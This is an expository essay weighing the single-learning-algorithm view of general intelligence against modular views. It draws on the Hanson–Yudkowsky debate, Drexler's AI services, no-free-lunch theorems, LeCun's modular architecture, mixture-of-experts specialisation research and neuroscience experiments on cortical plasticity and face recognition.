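Lenat's experience is one of five reasons Hanson gave in *Debating Yudkowsky* for thinking that powerful insights into the architecture of minds are rare.

Robin Hanson's most general reason comes from economics. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Innovations that are both very useful and widely applicable are rarer, and usually depend on many small supporting ones. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so an insight that greatly improved all of it would have to be among the rarest. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he adds that academic progress, measured by citations, is not "lumpy" in any field. That is reasonable evidence about what to expect by default. But citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which may differ greatly from how much it improves a machine, and Hanson accepts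 that bigger innovations occasionally happen.

Another reason is historical. Whatever first set humans apart did not immediately let them support a larger population, but it made the population they could support grow faster. Hanson thinks the same was true of farming and industry, and he infers that all three changes were mainly better ways of spreading innovations. The inference isn't very secure, because a better general learner would produce the same pattern. It would start with no more knowledge than its rivals and pull ahead only as it learned.

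Hanson also reports that many older AI researchers think supposedly new architectures nearly always rearrange old ones. Their experience deserves some weight, but a rearrangement can still matter a great deal. Yudkowsky could reply that human and chimpanzee brains are also rearrangements of the same parts.

Hanson's remaining reason is the record of AI successes up to 2011. Most came from running old methods on cheaper computers, and the biggest recent ones came from combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. Hanson also cites Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, who argued that large amounts of data are more useful than elegant theories. Watson is a good example of the modular view. Norvig's point is about content and fits the single-algorithm view equally well, since Sutton recommends a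 simple learner with a great deal of data.

There are two claims here, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the other. Hanson could be right that content matters far more than architecture even if a single algorithm learns all the content.

Hanson argues separately that the brain has many modules with different structures and that a single task may use many of them, according to notes of a conversation published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (2016). The more modules there are, the less a system gains from improving any one. If a task passes through ten modules that take equal time, doubling the speed of one cuts the total time by 5%. With a thousand such modules, the saving is 0.05%. Hanson compares minds to ecosystems, economies and large software systems, which typically improve through many small changes to their details. For the same reason, he doubts that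 a few more innovations would be enough to reach human-level intelligence.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that an improvement affects only one module. If one procedure produced all thousand modules, a better procedure could improve them all. This is probably the most important disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

If Hanson is right, self-improvement would look much like ordinary economic growth. A project that discovered a good architecture would still do better to trade for the rest of the world's knowledge than to relearn it all. Machines can run faster than brains and edit their own code, but Hanson notes that every competing team has these advantages. Many developers and users would each improve the parts they know best, and no system would get far ahead of the others for long.

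A commenter on Hanson's post objected that small insights can still add up to a large lead. If the best human researcher produces *H* insights a week, the first AI to surpass that person might produce 10*H* or 100*H*. Whether this gives the AI a large lead depends on how much everyone else produces. Ten thousand researchers who are each a tenth as productive as the best one would produce 1,000*H*, so a single AI at 100*H* would add only a tenth to the total. Ten copies of the AI would match them if the copies did not duplicate each other's insights. For Hanson's conclusion to hold, then, insights must be small, and rival teams must either get comparable AI soon afterwards or be able to copy or buy what the leader finds.

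### When the generality belongs to a collection of systems

Hanson's economy of improvers raises the possibility that no single system needs to be general. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). His basic unit is the AI service, a system that performs a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, within a set budget of time and resources. Some services do AI research by preparing data, proposing designs, and training and testing new systems. When no existing service can do a task, the research services build one that can. The collection is general because it can extend itself to any new task, even though each service is narrow.

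In Drexler's account, recursive self-improvement would happen through many services improving one another. A service that finds errors in training code can help improve the services that prepare data and propose designs, and these can later help build a better error-finder. No service rewrites itself or needs any goal beyond its current task. People already develop AI with tools of this kind, and the process becomes more automatic as services take over more of the steps.

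Drexler's account of AI as a collection of services makes the idea of a lone machine rewriting its own code less important, but it doesn't show that improvement would be slow or widely shared. A company that owned all the research services and kept the results to itself could pull ahead of everyone else, even though no single system did. The account also leaves open how the services learn, since gradient descent could train all of them.

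*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites Drexler as a forerunner and considers how general intelligence might emerge without anyone planning it. Its "patchwork AGI" is a network of agents that have complementary skills but individually fall short of general intelligence. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A assigns the tasks and combines the results. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.

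One language model could play all four parts, as in Anthropic's Research feature, if it had a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a network may be copies of a single model, which could help them work together. When they wrote, most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so single agents need the network less than they did.

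The economic part of their argument is stronger. Using the most capable model for every task is wasteful when a cheaper one is good enough, so businesses have a reason to buy specialised agents and software that directs each job to the right one. Scaffolds increase specialisation, because adapting one to legal work, for example, may make the agent worse at other things. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, make it cheaper to combine agents from different companies. However, this argument is about price, so it gives a good reason to expect many specialised systems even if one general system could do everything they do.

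Hanson would expect such a network to improve gradually, as agents gain skills and companies find uses for them. Tomašev and colleagues think this is possible, but they also describe a sudden version, in which somebody introduces a much better orchestrator, the system that divides up tasks and assigns them. The new orchestrator would make far better use of skills that already existed across the network. This is Papert's principle on a larger scale, and it means a system with many parts could still improve in one large jump. The jump might be hard to notice, since nobody routinely tests the whole network as they would a new model.

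### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some supporters of specialised systems cite mathematical results that David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, now known as the no-free-lunch theorems. In the simplest version, a learner sees the correct yes-or-no answers for some cases and has to predict the answers for the rest. Averaged over every possible way of assigning the answers, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right, so a sophisticated algorithm does no better than one that always predicts yes.

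*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning for three days, we predict whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N) before tasting it. There are eight possible histories. The table below compares two ways of predicting. One always predicts T. The other predicts T on the first day and then predicts the previous day's outcome.

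| What happens | Mistakes if we always predict T | Mistakes if we repeat yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 |

Both methods make 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. Each makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the same is true of all 128 possible methods, including one that predicts the opposite of whatever happened yesterday. This is because, whatever has happened so far, half of the remaining histories continue with T and half with N, so either prediction is right in half of them.

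The theorem applies equally to specialised and general algorithms, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A collection of specialised algorithms, together with a rule for choosing among them, is also a method of making predictions from data. Over all possible histories, it too gets exactly half of its predictions right.

The average gives every history equal weight, but in the real world some histories are more likely than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that giving every history the same probability amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the past then contains no information about the future. If the same cook makes the oatmeal every day, TTT and NNN are more likely than the other histories, and expecting the same as yesterday becomes a good method. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) states the general point mathematically: how well a learner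 generalises depends on how closely its assumptions match the probabilities of different problems in the real world. So every learner needs some bias, but the theorem doesn't determine whether it needs one or many.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a single bias, a preference for simplicity, can help with many kinds of problem. Like Solomonoff, they count data as simple if a short program can produce them. Almost all possible data sets are patternless and have no description much shorter than themselves. At most about one in a million can be shortened by even 21 bits, less than three letters of text. Real data, by contrast, can usually be compressed a great deal. If problems in vision, language and commerce all tend to have simple underlying patterns, a learner that prefers simple patterns can do well on all of them.

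Goldblum and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks on data unsuited to their design. These networks work well on photographs because they are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, yet the trained networks still made good predictions on new rows. In another experiment, GPT-3, an early large language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random weights, gave higher probabilities to simpler sequences.

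These results show that quite different problems share enough structure for one learner to handle them, but not that it will do so as well as a specialist would, or with as little data. Goldblum and colleagues also calculate that if a program tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and chose the best, that model's error rate on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate in the test. They count the models and the selection program as a single learner, but Hanson could just as well call them a collection of 100 million specialists.

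The theorem still appears in arguments for modular AI. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, begin with it and then add an assumption about the structure of the real world, as they have to. They suppose that there are *K* kinds of task and that the data for each lie on a separate surface with few dimensions, inside a space with many. A single model, they argue, has to learn the whole space, while a team of specialists can learn one surface each. With *N* examples, the errors shrink roughly as

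$$E_{\text{single}} \approx N^{-1/D} \qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{\text{team}} \approx K\,N^{-1/d}$$

where *D* is the number of dimensions of the space and *d* that of the most complicated surface. The difference can be enormous. If *D* is 20, *d* is 5 and there are ten tasks, reducing the error to a tenth takes about $10^{20}$ examples for the single model and $10^{10}$ for the team.

Most of this advantage comes from information that the calculation gives the team but not the single model. Each specialist works directly on its own simple surface, while the single model must cover the whole space, including regions where no data ever occur. A single learner can do much better with a very simple algorithm that copies the answer from the most similar example it has seen. If the surfaces don't overlap, the distance to that example depends on the number of dimensions of the surface, so the error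 shrinks at about the same rate as the team's without anyone dividing up the tasks.

Liao and colleagues call their second argument the "average trap". If two tasks need different weights, a model that does both must use a compromise that is ideal for neither. This can happen in a small model, but their proof assumes that each task has a single best setting of the weights nearby, and large networks usually have many settings that fit a task equally well. Some of these may suit both tasks, especially if the network can use different weights for different inputs. If so, the penalty comes from limited size or poor training, and a larger model may avoid it.

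Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a team of specialists also has drawbacks. The system has to send each problem to the right specialist, and routing mistakes become more common as the number of specialists grows. They calculate that performance is best at some intermediate number. They also accept that existing multi-agent systems often fail, which they attribute to badly designed connections between the agents.

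## Positions in between: a few designed parts, or specialised parts that are learned

If AI teams fail because of bad connections between agents, as Liao and colleagues suggest, one remedy is to use fewer parts and design them to work together from the start. Another is to let a general learning procedure form both the parts and the connections. Supporters of both approaches expect a generally intelligent system to contain specialised parts, but they disagree about how much of it people have to design.

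### A few designed parts

Nine years before he debated Hanson, Yudkowsky (2002) argued against the single-algorithm view in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He called intelligence a "supersystem" of subsystems that depend on one another, and blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain everything. He thought a mind needs subsystems for internal jobs that every kind of thinking uses, such as forming concepts, rather than a separate subsystem for every kind of task. He compared these subsystems to organs, since people need a heart to hunt but the heart isn't specialised for hunting.

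Yudkowsky arranged these jobs in five levels, each built on the one before: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He asked readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges, since sharp glass would cut the user. Producing that picture takes a visual system as well as the concepts "triangular" and "light bulb". A program that stores "light bulb" only as a word linked to other words cannot produce it. He thought leaving out a level could make AI look like a problem of missing knowledge. For comparison, a computer adds two 32-bit numbers with a small circuit, but recording every sum as a separate fact would take eighteen billion billion entries.

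In this design, programmers write the sensory systems and the code that forms and combines concepts, and the AI learns the concepts from experience. Language models are evidence against part of this design, because they learned to use concepts by training on text, without any hand-written sensory system. The five levels might still form inside a network during training, in which case nobody would have to design them.

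Yudkowsky used the name "seed AI" for a system designed to understand and modify itself. He expected it to begin by improving small parts of itself, for which programmers could supply simple measures of success, since a weak AI could not understand the whole. Early improvements would do little to speed up later ones. A more capable AI could rework the components it had already improved, but while there were only a few of these, people would still do most of the work. Recursive self-improvement needed a fairly intelligent system to start from, so in his view it was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He thought interdependent parts were a bigger obstacle for evolution than for a designer, because evolution rarely makes two changes that help only when they occur together, while a designer can plan both.

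In the same year, the entrepreneur Peter Voss proposed a simpler system in *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002). It would have a few closely integrated components: senses, a way to store knowledge, a way to act, and control over what it pays attention to. Programmers would build these, and the system would learn everything else, keeping all its knowledge and skills in one network. This is close to the single-algorithm view, since none of the components contains knowledge of a particular subject.

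Voss expected self-improvement to come in two phases. At first the system would learn more, using basic skills that programmers had coded. Later it would understand its own design well enough to improve it deliberately. He thought the computers of 2002 were powerful enough for this, and planned to reach animal-level abilities before attempting language. Language models, which started with language, needed vastly more computing power.

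Ben Goertzel, who founded the open-source AI project OpenCog, focuses more on how the parts help each other. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) defines cognitive synergy as processes that control the same system helping one another when they get stuck. For example, a process that reasons by logic may face far too many possible next steps, and one that recognises patterns may be able to suggest which are worth trying. This works only if the processes share their unfinished work, so *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) requires the specialised algorithms to have access to one another's internal states. OpenCog's designers choose the processes and the shared memory, and the system learns the contents. In the later paper, Goertzel expects learning or evolution to shape the algorithms too, under limits on energy, space and time.

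At a conference in 2024, Goertzel predicted that an AI with human-level engineering skill could redesign itself and become far more capable than people within a few years. Synergy gives some reason to expect that improving one process will help the others. But if processes read each other's internal states, changing one can also disrupt the others, and we can't tell from the definition of synergy alone which effect is larger.

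### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system made of six modules. A car approaching a bend shows how they would work together.

1. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from the car's sensors.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as steering and braking.
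3. The world model predicts what would happen if the car carried them out.
4. The cost module gives the predicted outcome a number, which is higher the worse the outcome. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, measures immediate harm such as damage to the car. Another part, the critic, estimates harm still to come.
5. The actor adjusts its proposal to lower the cost, carries out the first action, and the cycle starts again.

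A short-term memory keeps track of states and costs. The sixth module, the configurator, sets up the others for the task at hand.

LeCun would design the division into modules and hard-wire the intrinsic cost. Most of the rest would learn by gradient descent. A program could calculate how a small change in one module would affect the final cost, even through several other modules, so the modules could adapt to one another. The world model would learn mainly by predicting what happens next in videos. It would predict an abstract summary rather than every pixel. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate other cars but not the position of every leaf beside the road. All tasks would share one world model, so that knowledge gained in one could help with others. In this respect LeCun's design relies on a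 general learner as much as on specialised parts.

The configurator is the weakest part of LeCun's design. It has to break an unfamiliar task into smaller goals, which is a large part of general intelligence, but LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" module and does not explain how it would learn to do this.

LeCun also argued that larger language models would not be enough, partly because specifying a goal for one was "essentially impossible". That claim about goals has turned out to be wrong. People now give language-model agents goals in plain words, and the agents carry out long software tasks to reach them. His other argument, that video is much harder to predict than text because it contains so much irrelevant detail, doesn't depend on that claim.

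LeCun's design lets a system get better at predicting and planning but not change its intrinsic cost, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite even its utility function. He does not expect AI to take over its own development soon. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) is a conversation about AI and science that covers whether AI will make discoveries by itself. LeCun says it will be a tool for a long time, with scientists directing it much as they direct PhD students. He thinks a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing, which is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2011, but like Hanson, he doubts that a small team could get there alone.

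### How a mixture-of-experts network works

Many of the largest language models have a design that lets specialised parts form during training. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through many layers as a list of numbers. In an ordinary model, each layer has a block of neurons, called a feed-forward network, that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes the usual steps.

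1. A small network called the router gives each expert a score $r_i$ for the token. A formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one: $p_i = e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$.
2. The model picks the $k$ experts with the largest shares and runs only those.
3. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by that expert's share and adds up the results:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

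Here $x$ is the list of numbers for the token and $E_i(x)$ is expert $i$'s output for that token. Some models also have shared experts that run for every token. The table below works through a layer with four experts, of which the model runs two. Each expert outputs a long list of numbers, but the table follows just one of them.

| Expert | Router's score | Share | Expert's output | Contribution |
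|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.644 | 10 | 6.44 |
| B | 1 | 0.237 | 20 | 4.74 |
| C | 0 | 0.087 | not run | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.032 | not run | 0 |

The layer's output is 6.44 + 4.74 = 11.18.

Gradient descent trains the router and the experts together. Each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. If it happens to do slightly better on some kind of token, the router tends to send it more of them, and it improves further. Designers usually add a penalty to stop the router from relying on only a few experts. Wang and colleagues' models have 128 experts in each layer and run eight per token, so they use only about one billion of their 14 billion weights for each token. Engineers adopted this design mainly to reduce computation, and it does not require any expert to specialise in a subject.

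### What the experts specialise in

The router's choices reflect what a text is about. *GigaChat Family* (2025) reports how often each text activated each expert in a group of Russian language models. Grouping texts with similar counts produced clusters for sport, cooking, biology and programming. Experts can also favour a language. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares the weight that routers gave each expert on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts showed a measurable preference for one language, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

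A preference is much weaker than a speciality, though. *RouterInterp* (2026) identifies the twenty features of the text that best predict when a given expert will run, and groups them by meaning. The features are spread across many groups, whereas they would all belong to one if each expert covered a single subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that neurons that matter for only one subject sit in the same experts as neurons for other subjects, although some experts contain a disproportionate number for one subject. So these models do specialise, but much of their specialisation doesn't follow the boundaries engineers set between experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that a router's categories need not match human ones unless designers add an explicit objective.

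Wang and colleagues changed the training to encourage such a match. They reasoned that the tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. In their model, EMO, the router first picks a pool of experts for each document, perhaps 32 of the 128, and every token in the document has to use experts from that pool. The training uses no subject labels. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. In that model, tokens that used similar experts were typically the same part of speech, such as prepositions, while in EMO they came from texts on the same subject, such as health or US politics.

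The researchers then removed most of the experts and tested the rest on one subject at a time. With the most relevant quarter of its experts, EMO lost about one percentage point on average, while the standard model lost more than ten. With an eighth, EMO lost about three points and the standard model about fifteen. The complete EMO model did slightly worse than the standard one on four of five sets of tests, scoring 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics problems, for example. Wang and colleagues describe the two complete models as matching, but making the parts usable separately may have slightly reduced performance.

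### Specialised neurons without built-in experts

Specialised groups of neurons also form in models that have no router or experts. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six such models on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about physical objects, and reasoning about people.

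For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two questions by how strongly the model's answer depended on that activity. Two tasks from the same domain shared on average 12.9% of their most important neurons (the top 0.1% for each task), compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

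To check that these neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activity with what it would have been on the alternative question, and measured the model's accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
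|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The average of 25.9% depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 same-domain pairings. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1%. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words, so it isn't surprising that they use the same neurons. But the pattern held in every domain and in all six models.

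Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, which might have produced the grouping without any specialised reasoning. GPT-2, an early model, helps test this because it can represent the meanings of words but cannot solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning, so the finer division seems to come with the ability to reason.

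Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation prevents interference between skills. To predict the last pages of a detective novel, a model has to follow the grammar, narrow down the suspects, and judge their motives, all at once. If the same neurons did all three, their signals could get mixed up, and training that improved one skill could damage another. Specialisation here can't be explained by energy saving, as it often is in the brain, because training doesn't penalise a model for using more neurons.

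*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model with separate regions for language, for demanding mathematics, and for thinking about other people's minds. This is weaker evidence, because the training included an objective for how units are arranged in space, which encourages regions to form. The social region was also only slightly selective, with average responses to social and non-social material differing by 0.15 standard deviations. The difference was 1.39 for the language region, between the conditions used to test it.

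Some multilingual language models look like general systems with specialised additions, which the simplest version of either side's view doesn't allow for. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that disabled parts of such models. Disabling a core shared by the languages disrupted all of them, while disabling the parts specific to one language did less damage and left the model working overall.

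### How much this concedes to the single-algorithm view

Supporters of the single-algorithm view have largely won the argument about the learning procedure. The models that Han and colleagues studied had no built-in part for social reasoning, and EMO was trained without a list of subjects. It is now hard to argue that a machine needs innate modules for abilities like these.

People designed the networks, the router and EMO's rule about documents. These are general devices that contain no knowledge of medicine or politics, so they barely weaken the single-algorithm view. However, the standard model, with the same data and architecture as EMO, didn't form parts that worked well separately. Some design may therefore be necessary to get modules that engineers can use, even when a general procedure does all the learning.

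The modular view may still be right about the structure of the trained system. If interference pushes any capable learner to keep its skills apart, Hanson could be correct that a mind has many parts and that improving one does little for the others. The experiments with disabled neurons show which neurons a skill uses, but not whether training in physics would also improve social reasoning. They also don't show that specialisation is necessary. To test that, researchers would have to stop a model from forming separate parts and see whether it did worse than an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data.

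If learned parts are separate enough, a system could improve one of them without retraining the rest. In a preliminary test of this, Wang and colleagues took 32 of EMO's experts, trained them further as a small model, and put them back among the other 96. The full model did better than before, but not as well as the 32 experts had done on their own.

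## Is the human brain one learner or many specialised organs?

During training, the language models in Han and colleagues' experiments developed specialised neurons that nobody had designed. The human brain also has specialised regions, and both sides cite it because for a long time it was the only example of general intelligence. Yudkowsky's arguments from IQ and chimpanzees were about how the brain evolved. Experiments on how a brain develops during one lifetime give more direct evidence about whether its specialised parts exist before learning starts.

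### Evolved modules or a universal learner

*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (Cannell, 2015) contrasts two hypotheses. One, evolved modularity, is the view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compare the mind to a "crowded zoo" of programs. They think each program evolved to solve a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, finding food or choosing a mate, and that experience gives these programs data and adjusts them but does not create them.

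Cannell favours the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that people learn almost all their mental abilities. On this view, genes provide a learning mechanism, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits. His version has six main subsystems, so it is less uniform than its name suggests. One of them, the basal ganglia, learns to direct information between other parts of the brain, much as a computer's central processor controls its other chips. His version is closer to Voss's design, which has a few built-in components and learns its contents, than to AIXI.

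Cosmides's best-known evidence comes from the Wason card task, which most people fail when the rule is about letters and numbers. In 1989 she had people imagine a tribe in which a man may eat cassava root only if his face is tattooed, and asked which cards they would turn over to catch someone breaking the rule. About three quarters chose correctly. She inferred that people have an innate program for detecting cheats. The rule was unfamiliar, so they can't have learned the answer itself, but a general learner might have picked up the skill from the years of practice everyone has with permissions and obligations.

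Cannell also argues that the genome is too small to specify much. It has about three billion letters, worth two bits each, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections. That is more than 16,000 connections for every bit, so the genes can't contain a full wiring diagram. They could still encode innate modules, because six billion bits is 750 megabytes, and even a small fraction of that has room for many short programs.

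### A uniform cortex with everything in its usual place

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain and handles much of perception, language and reasoning. The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered in the 1950s that neurons in the cortex form vertical columns, and later proposed that every column performs the same basic operation. If so, an area handles sight or touch only because of what it is connected to. Cannell traces the universal learning hypothesis to this idea.

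The way the cortex grows partly supports Mountcastle. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes it as starting out as a uniform layered sheet. Genes then mark out regions, and neural activity helps form the finer structures within them. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp went further and held that the cortex is a blank slate at birth, according to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*. But the adult cortex is only roughly uniform. In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann divided it into about fifty areas based on how their cells were arranged. The cerebellum, which lies beneath the back of the cortex and has a quite different design, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons.

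The areas also lie in nearly the same places in every healthy brain. Cannell grants that this consistency seems to favour evolved modules. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* recounts that by the 1990s researchers had found at least 25 areas for vision, eight for touch and five for hearing in macaque monkeys.

The brain's layout is consistent from person to person, which is good evidence for innate connections but not for innate algorithms. Reading shows why. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so natural selection has not had time to build a reading module. Yet literate people recognise written words with nearly the same small patch of visual cortex, probably because that patch is good at fine detail and is connected to language areas. If connections are similar in everyone, a general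 learner will put the same skill in the same place.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Ferrets are born with very immature brains, so surgeons can redirect nerve fibres that are still growing. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on ferrets one day after birth. They removed one of the places where fibres from the eyes normally end and cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

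When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them stripes at different angles. Each neuron in a normal visual cortex responds most strongly to a certain angle. Neurons that respond most strongly to the same angle sit together in patches, and in some places the patches for every angle meet at a point, like the blades of a pinwheel. The auditory cortex of an ordinary ferret did not respond to the stripes. In the rewired ferrets, neurons in the auditory cortex were as selective for angle as those in a normal visual cortex, and they formed patches and pinwheels too.

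However, the map was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, with larger patches and 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre instead of 4.5. Connections within the rewired cortex had also become partly like those in visual cortex. When Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at one spot, it showed up in about twelve separate clusters of connected cells, as in visual cortex, compared with four in normal auditory cortex. But the clusters were larger than those in visual cortex.

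An earlier experiment, *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, found that the layout of the whole area could change. Auditory cortex normally arranges sounds along one dimension, from low to high pitch, but in rewired ferrets it contained a two-dimensional map of what the eye sees.

The ferrets could use these signals. Researchers trained some of them to respond one way to light and another to sound, then flashed lights where only the rewired pathway could detect them. The ferrets gave the response they had learned for light, but stopped doing so after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. They could also distinguish wide stripes from narrow ones, though their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal.

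Cannell's conclusion that auditory cortex can become visual cortex "just by receiving visual data" goes further than the results. Mriganka Sur, who led the research, said in the MIT News article *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn to 'see'* that the rewired cortex had a "less graceful organization" and that experience does not write on a blank slate. Cannell suggests that damage from the surgery may explain the difference, which is possible. The experiment still shows that a large part of what makes visual cortex visual comes from its input.

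### Seeing with the tongue and with echoes

People can learn to use senses they did not evolve. In one device for blind people, a camera sends its picture to a grid of electrodes on the tongue, which give stronger pulses for brighter parts of the scene. With practice, users can make out simple shapes and movement. Ptito and colleagues (2005) taught blindfolded sighted people and people blind from birth to judge a shape's orientation in this way. After a week of training, the task activated the visual cortex in the blind group but not in the sighted group.

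Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. In a study Cannell cites, Thaler and colleagues (2011) played two such people recordings of clicks with their echoes, and the same recordings with the echoes removed. Their visual cortex responded more to the recordings with echoes, while their auditory cortex responded about equally to both. Cannell thinks the brain must be able to assemble new skills from whichever areas are suitable, because echolocation needs very precise timing between movement and hearing.

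Echolocation and tongue vision are hard to explain with a fixed set of modules, but they are weaker evidence that the visual cortex has taken on a new function. A scan can show that an area is active during a task without showing that the task depends on it, and the echolocation study had only two blind participants.

### Recognising faces

Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but still recognise most other things. One man took up sheep farming after a series of strokes and learned to tell his sheep apart by their faces, though he could no longer recognise people. Another man had great trouble identifying ordinary objects after a head injury but recognised faces normally. The adult brain must therefore use partly separate machinery for faces. However, injury could damage a learned module just as selectively as an innate one.

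A case that Farah and colleagues reported in 2000 is harder to explain with the universal learning hypothesis. A boy who suffered brain damage when he was one day old still could not recognise faces at sixteen, although he was much better with objects. If cortex is all-purpose, some undamaged part of it should have learned to recognise faces in those sixteen years. This is only one case, but it suggests that very few areas of cortex can recognise faces well.

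Babies provide evidence on both sides. Pascalis and colleagues (2002) found that six-month-olds could tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but nine-month-olds could do it only with human faces. Psychologists call this perceptual narrowing, and it also happens with speech sounds that are absent from a baby's language. In a later experiment, parents regularly showed their babies a picture book of monkey faces from six months onwards, and at nine months these babies could still tell monkeys apart. So face recognition becomes specialised for whatever faces a baby sees, whether or not genes set aside a brain area for it.

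Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys that never saw a face, because their caretakers wore welding masks. The monkeys did not develop the usual face areas, but did develop areas that responded to hands. Yet Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* that in people born blind, the usual face area responds to faces they touch. These findings are compatible if innate connections determine where a face area can form, and experience of faces, by sight or touch, makes it form there.

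### Makin and Krakauer's objection

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) that researchers have badly misread experiments like the one on ferrets. They think a brain area never takes on a truly new function, even in infancy, but only makes more use of capacities it already had. They would accept that an area had reorganised if it received a new kind of input and performed a computation it does not normally perform, and if the rest of the brain used the result to guide behaviour.

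They also think brain maps have misled people. According to the University of Cambridge, Makin temporarily blocked the nerve to people's forefingers. Researchers usually assign each spot in the hand area to the finger that activates it most, so the forefinger's territory seemed to pass to its neighbours. But the same apparent shift appeared when her team analysed scans from before the block and left out the forefinger. The neighbouring fingers had already been activating that territory, but more weakly than the forefinger did.

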